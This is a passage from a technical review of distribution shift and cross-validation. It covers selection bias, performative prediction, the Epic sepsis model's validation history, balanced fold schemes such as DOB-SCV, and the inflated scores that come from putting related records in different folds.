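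Flexible models reduce this problem because they can come closer to the true relation everywhere. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are approximately well specified for this reason. But Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that flexibility alone is not always enough. They studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit very general curves, in cases where the model still cannot represent the true function, for instance because the function has jumps and the model's curves are smooth. With more data, the fit approaches the best approximation for the training inputs. That approximation may be poor for the deployment inputs unless the fitting gives more weight to cases that are common in deployment.

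## Why training data and deployment data differ

An analyst who knows what caused a shift can often work out which part of the joint distribution changed without waiting for deployment labels. For example, the analyst may know how a bank chose its customers, or that a laboratory replaced a machine.

### Selection bias

A bank that trains a model to predict defaults has repayment records only for the people it lent to. It will use the model on everyone who applies, including people like those it used to turn down. Credit analysts use the term "reject inference" for the problem of learning about such applicants.

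Let $s = 1$ if a case enters the training data and $s = 0$ if it does not. The training distribution is then the deployment distribution restricted to cases with $s = 1$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x,y) = Q(x,y)\,\frac{\Pr(s=1\mid x,y)}{\Pr(s=1)}.$$

Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to what the probability of selection depends on. The lending examples here are illustrations.

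| Selection depends on | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | A disk failure destroys a random tenth of the loan records | No shift |
| Input only | The bank favours applicants with high recorded incomes | Covariate shift |
| Label only | An analyst keeps every default but only one in ten repaid loans | Prior probability shift |
| Both | Loan officers also interview applicants and do not record their impressions | Any kind, or a mixture |

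The disk failure destroys some of the bank's data but does not bias the rest. If 5% of loans default, the analyst who discards most of the repaid loans raises the share of defaults in the file to 34%.

The difference between a recorded income and an unrecorded interview is easiest to see in the relation of label to input:

$$P(y\mid x) = Q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\Pr(s=1\mid x,y)}{\Pr(s=1\mid x)}.$$

If selection depends only on what the bank recorded, the fraction is 1 and the relation is the same in both distributions. Now suppose that, among applicants with identical records, half have secure jobs and default 5% of the time, while the other half default 25% of the time. Their overall default rate is 15%. An officer who learns about the job in the interview approves 90% of the first half and 30% of the second. Three quarters of the approved applicants then have secure jobs, and the default rate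 among them all is

$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 25\% = 10\%.$$

A model that predicts 10% for these records will look right in cross-validation, because every fold contains only approved loans. If the bank then drops the interviews and scores all applicants, the prediction is five points too low. If the bank keeps the interviews and scores only people who pass them, 10% is correct and there is no shift.

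Banks usually keep the applications of people they reject. They can therefore estimate how likely each kind of applicant was to get a loan, and reweight the approved applicants to correct for selection on recorded inputs. This fails if the old policy was a strict cutoff, because nobody below it was approved and there are no cases there to reweight. The bank must then extrapolate from people above the cutoff, or lend to some people below it and see whether they repay.

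When selection also depends on the label, the best-known correction is the economist James Heckman's, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe. The analyst first models who gets approved. For each approved applicant, this model yields a term that is large when the applicant's record made approval unlikely, which suggests that the officer saw something favourable. The analyst then adds that term as an input to the model of repayment. The proof assumes that both models are linear with correlated Gaussian noise. In practice, the method also needs a variable that affects approval but not repayment, such as which officer was on duty. Without one, the added term nearly duplicates the other inputs and corrects little.

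Like banks, employers and hospitals see outcomes for only some people: employers see the performance only of those they hired, and hospitals see some diagnoses only in patients whom a doctor chose to test. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate a model's risk in a new population when the old data are missing labels in this way. They have to assume that, among people with the same recorded features, whether someone has a label is unrelated to what the label would be. This assumption can't be tested with the available data, so justifying it requires knowing how the decisions were made.

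### Changes over time, between places and in measurement

Selection can underrepresent or omit parts of the deployment population, but it cannot add inputs that never occur in deployment. If the training data include such inputs, there must be another cause. Often the two sets of data come from different times or places, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a non-stationary environment. Their examples include a satellite image classifier used in a new season or terrain, and a mailing campaign that moves to a city with different customers.

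Such changes can affect any factor of the joint distribution. A city with older residents produces covariate shift if people of a given age respond to the mailing as before. A flu season produces prior probability shift if the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. If a competitor starts offering a better deal, the same customers respond less often, which is concept shift.

Changes in measurement are easier to misread, because the people and their outcomes may not have changed. Suppose a laboratory buys a machine that reads 10% higher than the old one. A patient who would have scored 100 now scores 110, so the risk associated with a reading of 110 is different, which for the model is concept shift.

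The effect of such a change is hard to predict. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* looked for shifts in hospital data after several known events. Two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version, and no data shift resulted. At another hospital, changes in how many patients had two other blood tests did produce shifts. Models transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals but not the other way, possibly because academic hospitals treat most of the kinds of patients seen elsewhere as well as unusual cases.

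### Adversaries

Spammers and fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the model. A spammer whose messages stop getting through will reword them until they do. This changes $P(x\mid \text{spam})$, and therefore the probability that a message with given wording is spam, though the share of spam and the content of legitimate mail may stay the same. In the causal terms of the previous section, this is concept shift, because being spam determines the wording. Adversaries can also cause other kinds of shift, for example by sending more spam.

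Most shifts don't tend to hurt the model, which is why the total variation bound was so loose in the example of two regions. But an adversary looks for cases the model gets wrong, so the error rate can rise by almost as much as the bound allows. Suppose half of all mail is spam, a filter catches 95% of it, and spammers rewrite a random 40% of their messages so that all the rewritten ones get through. The error rate rises by $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 95\% = 19$ percentage points, and the bound allows a rise of at most 20 because the rewriting changes a fifth of all mail.

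Held-out data are a poor guide to how well a new spam filter will work once spammers respond to it. The data contain messages that spammers wrote to get past the previous filter, and cross-validation measures how well the new filter would have handled those. They contain no responses to the new filter because nobody has deployed it yet.

### Feedback from the model's own predictions

Predictions can change outcomes even when nobody wants to defeat the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. The deployment distribution then depends on the model. Write $Q_f$ for the distribution that results from deploying $f$. The risk that matters is

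$$R_{Q_f}(f),$$

while the validation data come from $Q_g$, where $g$ is the previous model, or from a world with no model.

A deployed model can change the outcomes it predicts, as traffic forecasts do. Suppose a road takes 60 minutes when nobody forecasts its traffic, and each minute an app forecasts deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. Trained on data from before its release, the app forecasts 60 minutes, and the trip takes 30. Retrained on that result, it forecasts 30, and the trip takes 45. With further retraining, the trip takes 37.5 minutes, then 41.25, and eventually settles at 40, because a forecast of 40 minutes leads to a 40-minute trip.

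Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the distribution it creates. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for repeated retraining to reach a stable point, and show that its loss is then close to the minimum. In the traffic example, the condition is that drivers do not react too strongly. If each forecast minute saved 1.2 minutes instead of half a minute, every round of retraining would overshoot by more than the last.

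The idea is much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the subject, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that the influence of published forecasts on the economy necessarily invalidated them. Later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. But such a forecast matches only outcomes after publication, so validation on earlier data will score it badly. In the traffic example, the correct forecast of 40 minutes is off by 20 minutes on the historical data.

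The kind of shift depends on how people respond to the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their finances to obtain a better credit score. If they become no more likely to repay, the same financial record now indicates a higher risk, which is concept shift. If a low score leads some people to pay off debts and become safer borrowers, the shift may be only in the inputs.

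In medicine, people usually make predictions in order to act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors respond to a prediction with fluids and drugs and prevent the drop, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. An analyst who sees only predictions and outcomes might withdraw the model, even though it helped doctors prevent the drop.

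In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) consider a clinic that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and now gives it only to those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefit from it most.

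The model's performance is measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose slow-growing and fast-growing tumours are equally common and that, with treatment, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. A model that ranks slow-growing tumours above fast-growing ones has an AUROC of 0.60. If doctors use the model to withhold treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, and survival in that group falls to 30%, the AUROC rises to 0.70. It rises because withholding treatment causes more deaths among the patients the model had already ranked as less likely to survive.

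van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. If it had changed any decision that mattered, the outcomes would have changed and the old predictions would no longer fit. Their proofs cover a simplified case, with one yes-or-no feature and a clinic that previously treated everyone or no one. But the warning applies more widely, because stable accuracy alone does not show that a model does good.

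### Telling shift from overfitting

A model can perform poorly in deployment because of overfitting or distribution shift, though people often blame overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new cases than on its training cases, even when both come from the same source, whereas shift affects performance only when the source changes. Telling the two apart therefore requires the model's scores on training cases, held-out cases from the same source, and deployment cases.

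Suppose the model for regions A and B in the previous section had an error rate of 1% on its training cases. The increase from 1% to 3.8% on held-out cases reflects overfitting, while the increase from 3.8% to 11% in deployment reflects distribution shift. If the held-out cases were used in tuning, some of the second increase may also be due to overfitting. The held-out and deployment samples must also be large enough to rule out chance.

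*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010, comparing its performance on patients from that period and from 2017–2019. Among 100 later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its performance in the earlier period. Overfitting to individual training patients does not explain the difference, because it would have hurt performance in both periods.

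That comparison does not show whether the old model is out of date or the new patients are harder to predict. Fitting a new model to recent data helps to distinguish the two. If the new model does much better on recent patients, the old one has learned a relation or a mix of patients that no longer holds. If it does no better, the cases have probably become harder, and retraining will not help.

When a model is deployed at several sites, the pattern of errors can also help show whether they come from distribution shift or overfitting. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, used records from six hospitals in America, Europe and Japan to predict whether cancer would return after liver surgery. They fitted models at one hospital and tested them at others. Predicted risks matched observed ones less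 well when the two hospitals' data differed more, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. An overfitted model would tend to do badly at every other hospital, however similar the data. However, the correlations partly reflect how the difference was measured, because the measure includes outcomes and predictions will naturally fit less well at a hospital with a different recurrence rate. The same hospitals also appear in multiple pairs, so the comparisons provide less independent evidence than the same number of entirely separate pairs would.

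### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's records. The model, a penalised logistic regression, produced a new score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes. Epic built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

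In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the sample as 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

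Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning needed before real use and had picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients. But the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases. Epic also said that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. Those patients were 7% of the sepsis cases, the same figure the Michigan researchers cited as evidence of how little the model added.

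Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, offered a better defence of Epic's analysis in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute. He said the analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of American health agencies and left out scores that came too late to be useful. The label therefore differed between the two evaluations, so some of the drop in measured performance would have appeared even with the same patients.

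Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and changed only which of the model's scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Scores before any sign that clinicians had begun to test for or treat sepsis | 0.47 |

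The model and the hospital were the same throughout. The model used antibiotics as an input, and an order for them is strong evidence that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Its high scores after such an order are accurate but add nothing to what the doctor knows. This is leakage, meaning that the evaluation includes information that would not be available when a prediction could help. The last figure somewhat understates the model's performance, because earlier scores are also based on less data.

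Differences between hospitals also contributed. Epic had trained the model at three organisations, and Kamran and colleagues note that Michigan was not one of them. A later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, summarised in IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Overfitting probably explains little of the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63, since a penalised logistic regression has little capacity to memorise 405,000 encounters. Nobody has separated the effects of labels, timing and patients on that drop, and the published numbers are not enough to do so.

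The COVID-19 pandemic then abruptly changed the mix of patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first case. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled routine surgery, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so it shows a large shift in the inputs but not a rise in the error rate. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

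Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method based on decision trees, and each hospital system can fit it to its own past patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. These changes address the difference between hospitals and the difference in labels.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it was higher at every site. This time the developer's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the outside results. Even so, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases at each site, only 13% to 26% of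 flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37, so one site's threshold would have worked badly at another.

Feedback may have made the new version look more accurate than it was. Doctors could see its alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis required that they had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted these orders could therefore help a patient meet the definition, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common after the change than before, which suggests that the effect was small.

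In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the second version of the model without showing anyone its scores. They trained it on about 250,000 encounters from 2023 at a Massachusetts hospital group and tested it on 198,494 from 2024. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

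The mix of patients mattered even more than the definition. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and the model could easily distinguish most of these from sepsis cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 figure was only 0.75. A hospital that evaluated the same model only on admitted patients would therefore report a much lower score, even if the model worked as well there as it did elsewhere for each kind of patient.

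## Sparse data and the differences that splitting creates

Small samples cause two problems for cross-validation. Some kinds of case may be too rare in the data for anyone to tell how well the model handles them. Random folds of a small sample also differ from one another, so the model is trained on one mix of cases and validated on another. Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera (2012), in *Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation*, call these differences partition-induced dataset shift. Neither problem involves a change in the population. Better ways of forming folds can make them more alike, but measuring performance on rare cases requires more data.

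### Rare cases

Suppose a data set covers 300 patients, three of whom have a rare kidney condition, and cross-validation finds no errors on those three. If the true error rate on such patients is $p$, the chance of three correct predictions is $(1-p)^3$. The largest $p$ compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^3 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 63\%.$$

The model may be excellent on these patients, or it may be wrong more often than right.

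This uncertainty matters little while the condition is rare. If 1% of deployment cases have it, they could add at most 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. In a kidney clinic where 20% of patients have it, they could add between 0 and $0.2 \times 63\% = 12.6$ points. An analyst who knew the error rates for regions A and B in the earlier example could recalculate the overall rate for any mix, but that isn't possible here because the error rate for patients with the condition is unknown.

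Lowering the upper limit to 5% would require testing 59 such patients with no errors. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 5,900 patients, so recruiting them at the clinic is usually cheaper. Giving the three existing patients more weight can't replace recruiting more, because it reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of independent, equally weighted cases that would give the same precision.

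Sparse regions are hard to avoid when a model has many inputs. If we divide the range of each input into ten intervals, 300 cases average 30 per interval with one input and three per cell with two. Three inputs give 1,000 cells, at least 700 of them empty, and six give a million. Real data are less scattered than this suggests, because inputs tend to be correlated and cases cluster in some cells. A model can also predict well in an empty cell if the label depends on the inputs there much as it does nearby. But we cannot check this with held-out cases, because none of them lie in that cell either.

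### How random folds come to differ

Now divide the 300 patients at random into ten folds of 30. The probability that a given fold contains none of the three patients with the kidney condition is

$$\frac{270}{300}\times\frac{269}{299}\times\frac{268}{298} \approx 73\%.$$

If a dataset contains only three patients of a particular type and is split at random into ten folds, at least seven folds will contain none of them. Usually the three land in different folds, so the model that predicts for each one has trained on the other two. In about 1% of splits, all three land in the same fold, and the model that predicts for them has trained on no patients of that type. The final model trains on all three.

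The proportions of common classes also vary between folds, and since every patient is in either the training or the validation data, a surplus in one means a deficit in the other. If 30 of the 300 patients have the outcome and one fold of 30 patients happens to get six of them, that fold is 20% positive while its training data are 8.9% positive. The model is then trained on data where the outcome is rarer than in the full sample and tested on data where it is more common.

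For an average loss, such accidents add noise but no bias, because the proof in the first section covers all random folds, including the unlucky ones. Better folds can make a single run depend less on luck. If they also lower the average error, they move the estimate below the risk of a model trained on $n - n/k$ cases. The estimate may then be closer to the risk of the final model, or it may be too low.

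The proof does not cover the AUROC, which compares pairs of cases instead of averaging over single ones. In leave-one-out CV, the two members of a pair get their scores from different models. Suppose 50 of 100 cases are positive, and a model ignores the inputs and predicts the share of positives in its training data. When the held-out case is positive, 49 of the other 99 are positive and the prediction is 49.5%. When it is negative, the prediction is 50.5%. Every negative case therefore gets a higher score than every positive one, and the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

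### Stratified folds

Stratified cross-validation gives every fold the same share of each class, or as close to it as possible. The analyst shuffles the cases of each class separately and divides them evenly among the folds. This removes prior probability shift between the folds and is standard practice for classification.

Estimates can be biased even when the folds have nearly equal shares of positive cases. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes simulations with five cases per fold in which the AUROC should have been 0.5. When 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of cases were positive, every fold could match the overall share exactly, and the estimate averaged 0.50. When 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were positive, no fold could match the overall share, and the estimates all fell below 0.45.

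The distortion can also change which model looks best. Gene-activity data often predict a patient's outcome only weakly, and *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* simulates such a case. Without stratification, a support vector machine classifier with a straight boundary looked worse than one with a curved boundary, but it was clearly better once the folds were balanced. A simple classifier that ignores class frequencies showed no significant bias.

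Stratification spreads rare cases evenly across folds but does not add more of them. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 20 of 120 cases are positive. A random fold of 12 would contain no positives about 10% of the time, while five stratified folds contain four each. Over 20 repetitions with different stratified splits, accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 90.8%, and the share of positives that the model found ranged from 50% to 65%. Averaging the repetitions removes most of this variation, but the estimate still depends on the same 20 positives. The model found 12 of them on average, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to 81%.

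### DOB-SCV: spreading near neighbours over the folds

Stratified folds can still differ in their inputs. Distribution optimally balanced stratified cross-validation (DOB-SCV), which Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera introduced, tries to prevent this by putting similar cases in different folds. For each class separately:

1. Pick at random a case that is not yet in a fold.
2. Find its $k-1$ nearest neighbours among the remaining cases of the same class.
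3. Put these $k$ cases in $k$ different folds.
4. Repeat until no cases are left.

Suppose one class has eight people, with incomes of 10, 11, 12, 13, 50, 51, 52 and 53 thousand, and there are four folds. If the algorithm starts with 11, it assigns the four low incomes to four different folds and then does the same with the high ones, so every fold gets one low and one high income. Ordinary stratified folds would have this balance only 23% of the time.

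An older method, DB-SCV, moves from each case to its nearest remaining neighbour and assigns the cases to the folds in turn. A single poor path through the data can therefore affect every fold, whereas DOB-SCV starts a new path after every $k$ cases. Both methods depend on how the analyst scales the inputs, and both work less well when there are many inputs. With ten inputs spread evenly and independently, a cube that holds 1% of the cases must cover 63% of each input's range, so the nearest neighbours may not be very similar.

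Moreno-Torres and colleagues compared four ways of forming folds: stratified CV, DB-SCV, DOB-SCV, and a maximally shifted method that fills each fold with near neighbours to create as much covariate shift as possible. They used nine classifiers and 27 two-class data sets with 80 to 5,644 cases each.

As a reference, they averaged each classifier's AUROC on each data set over 200 stratified partitions. They then compared every pair of classifiers with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the differences on the 27 data sets to test whether one classifier is better overall. They kept the pairs with a p-value of at most 0.1, about 20 of the 36. They ran 100 separate CV experiments with each method and counted how often a single experiment gave a p-value no larger than the reference p-value for the same pair.

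| CV experiment | Stratified | DB-SCV | DOB-SCV | Maximally shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two folds, repeated five times | 31.5% | 51.3% | 52.7% | 1.3% |
| Five folds, repeated twice | 39.8% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 0.0% |
| Ten folds, once | 45.3% | 51.1% | 49.9% | 1.8% |
| Average | 38.9% | 51.7% | 52.7% | 1.0% |

They concluded that partition-induced covariate shift makes single experiments less reliable, and recommended DOB-SCV. The evidence for DOB-SCV is weaker than the averages suggest, because with ten folds, a common choice in practice, its advantage over stratified CV was less than five points and DB-SCV did slightly better.

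The criterion for a match is very strict, so the 38.9% also does not mean that stratified CV picks the wrong classifier most of the time. In the five-fold reference, C4.5, a decision tree method, beat PART, a rule-based method, on all 27 data sets. An experiment therefore matched only if C4.5 won on all 27 again, which happened in only 30 of the 100 DOB-SCV experiments. On two of the data sets the reference scores differed by less than 0.003, so small chance differences in the folds could reverse the order. An experiment in which C4.5 won on 26 of the 27 would have led to the same conclusion, but it counted as a failure. If noise raised the p-value as often as it lowered it, even a good method would match only about half the time.

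The criterion would also count an experiment as a match if it exaggerated the difference between two classifiers, so a high match rate does not by itself show that the experiments are accurate.

Most importantly, the reference came from the same data as the experiments. It therefore measures stability, meaning how closely one CV experiment agrees with the average of many, rather than error in deployment. If a data set has only three patients with a kidney condition, all 200 partitions contain the same three. Even the 1.0% for maximally shifted folds shows only that they predict the score from ordinary folds poorly. They might be a better guide to how a model will perform in unfamiliar regions of the input space. *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection Under Domain Shift* recommends making the training and validation sets as different as possible when choosing a model for such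 conditions.

An analyst can also get more stable estimates by repeating ordinary stratified CV. Moreno-Torres and colleagues counted how many repetitions each method needed before more hardly changed the average scores. With ten folds, stratified CV needed about 60, the maximally shifted method 86, and DOB-SCV 54, about a tenth fewer than stratified CV.

### Do balanced folds bring the estimate closer to the true error?

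In regression the label is a number, so there are no classes to balance. Sáez and Romero-Béjar (2022), in *Impact of Regressand Stratification in Dataset Shift Caused by Cross-Validation*, sorted the cases by label and put neighbouring cases in different folds. They also tried coarser stratification, dividing the sorted cases into between two and 100 groups and spreading each group over the folds. They used 28 data sets and five algorithms, and repeated each kind of split 1,000 times. Finer stratification made the training and validation labels more alike and generally lowered the estimated error.

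Sáez and Romero-Béjar interpret the lower error as a less biased estimate. A lower estimate is better only if it is closer to the final model's error, and they had no separate test data to check this. They also mention a 1992 study by Breiman and Spector that found no significant benefit from stratifying regression data.

Angelike and Papenberg (2025), in *Preventing Dataset Shift During Cross-Validation*, compared cross-validation estimates with errors on unseen data. They formed folds by anticlustering, which makes groups as similar to one another as possible, and fitted linear regressions to simulated and real data. Balancing the inputs and the label together reduced the bias of the cross-validation estimate, but balancing the relation between them did not.

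The benefit shrank as $R^2$ rose, that is, as the model explained more of the variation in the label, probably because there was less bias to remove. For example, when least squares is fitted to ten inputs and 100 cases, five-fold cross-validation trains on only 80 cases at a time. By the formula behind the first section's simulation, this raises the expected squared error from $1.112\sigma^2$ to $1.145\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If the label has a variance of 1, the increase is 0.026 when $R^2$ is 0.2 but only 0.003 when it is 0.9. Balanced folds are therefore most likely to be worth using when there are few data and predictions are poor.

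Results for repeated random splits also suggest that balancing reduces the variance of the error estimate more than it changes the average. In *Subsampling Bias and The Best-Discrepancy Systematic Cross Validation* (2019), stratification lowered the variance by 7% to 15%, depending on the model, and the average by 1% to 2%. A method that spreads the splits more evenly over the data lowered the variance by 23% to 30% and the average by 4% to 12%.

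*A Comparative Study of the Use of Stratified Cross-Validation* (Szeghalmy and Fazekas, 2023) is the largest later test of DOB-SCV, covering 420 data sets in which one class is much rarer than the other. Szeghalmy and Fazekas combined four types of classifier with many oversampling methods, which add copies or synthetic examples of the rare class to the training data. DOB-SCV gave slightly higher scores than stratified CV, and the difference was statistically significant. Randomness in the oversampling did not explain it, since two runs on the same DOB-SCV folds did not differ significantly.

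The gap between the two methods grew when the classes overlapped more or consisted of more separate clusters, which makes sense because random folds can easily miss a small cluster. An earlier study by López and colleagues found that the gap also grows as the rare class becomes rarer. Szeghalmy and Fazekas could not confirm this, and found that the choice of classifier and oversampling method mattered much more than the choice of folds. Their study is limited in the same way as the regression study, because a higher score is not necessarily a more accurate one.

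Spezia, Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza (2025), in *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation*, tested a related idea on 20 data sets. They grouped similar cases within each class into clusters and spread each cluster over the folds. They describe one version of this method as superior to stratified CV when the classes are of similar size, but the difference was not significant in their own tests. With classes of unequal size and ten folds, stratified CV had the smallest bias in 30 of 40 combinations of data set and classifier. They estimated the true score by averaging over 100 stratified random splits of the same data, which may have favoured stratified CV.

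Spezia and colleagues also describe an earlier study by their group that included DOB-SCV. In that study, more elaborate folds showed some promise when there were few folds, but stratified CV was preferable with ten folds or unequal classes. This fits the 2012 results, where the advantage of DOB-SCV was largest with two folds. Repeated stratified CV is therefore a reasonable default for most classification problems, and DOB-SCV is worth considering when each fit takes so much computation that the analyst can run only a few.

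DOB-SCV also assumes that near neighbours are unrelated cases. If they are two scans of the same patient, putting them in different folds leaves a near copy of a validation case in the training data.

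## Related records in different folds

Two scans of one patient usually resemble each other more than scans of two different patients do, and the same is true of soil samples from one field or recordings from one machine. When a data set contains several records from each source, random folds put some of a source's records in the training data and others in the validation data. The validation score then measures how well the model predicts further records from sources in the training data. This score can be far too high as an estimate of how well the model will predict records from new sources.

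### How a model comes to recognise the source

In an extreme case, a clinic has 1,000 records, 20 from each of 50 patients, and half the patients have a disease. Every record identifies its patient, as a fingerprint would, but contains no information about the disease. The model gives each new record the label of the most similar training record.

1. Random ten-fold CV holds out 100 records at a time. Each held-out record has 19 companions from the same patient, and on average about 17 of them are in the training data.
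2. The most similar training record is one of these companions. It has the right label, because all of a patient's records have the same diagnosis.
3. The model therefore gets every held-out record right, and CV reports an error rate of zero.
4. A new patient has no records in the training data. The most similar record belongs to a stranger with an unrelated diagnosis, so the model is wrong half the time.

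This is the failure of independence mentioned in the first section. It doesn't require a distribution shift, since the new patients may come from the same population as the old ones.

Real records mix signs of identity with signs of disease, so the gap is usually smaller. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the gap with 600 short segments of brain-wave recordings, 20 from each of 30 people. Random folds give an accuracy of 97.0%, and holding out one person at a time gives 71.0%. In another example, with images of both eyes of 200 patients, accuracy falls from 95.0% to 81.5% when each patient's eyes stay together. With random folds, the other eye of a patient in the test data would be in the training data 90% of the time. They chose these accuracies in advance for teaching, so the examples explain the mechanism but are not evidence of the gap's usual size.

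Repeating the cross-validation does not expose the problem. In the brain-wave example, accuracy varied only from 96.7% to 98.3% across the random folds, because every fold contained people whose other recordings were in the training data.

### How many independent cases the records are worth

Related records also make a score less precise than their number suggests, even when the folds are right. Suppose we test a fixed model on $G$ new patients with $m$ records each, $n = Gm$ in all. If each loss has variance $\sigma^2$ and two losses from the same patient have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average loss is

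$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

With independent records the bracket would be 1. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If a test set has 20 records from each of 50 patients, and the model's errors on the same patient's records have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is $1000/(1 + 19 \times 0.5) \approx 95$. If the model errs on 12% of the records, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 1,000 independent records.

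Collecting more records from the same patients hardly helps. Doubling the number per patient from 20 to 40 raises the effective sample size from 95 to 98, and no number of records can raise it above $G/\rho = 100$. Collecting ten records from each of 100 patients takes the same 1,000 records and gives an effective sample size of 182.

The formula depends on the correlation between losses, which may be much lower than the correlation between records. Baygin and colleagues count their 600 brain-wave segments as 30 independent units, which would be right if $\rho$ were 1. But accuracy in their example has a standard deviation of 10.9 points across people, and chance alone would produce about 10.1 with 20 segments per person. The average accuracy is therefore about as precise as it would be with 500 independent segments. Counting people instead of segments is the cautious choice when nobody has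 estimated $\rho$.

### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

Keeping each patient's records together is not enough if different patients share something else, such as a hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept all of a patient's images on one side of the split so that a network could not score well by recognising patients, but it could still recognise which hospital an image came from.

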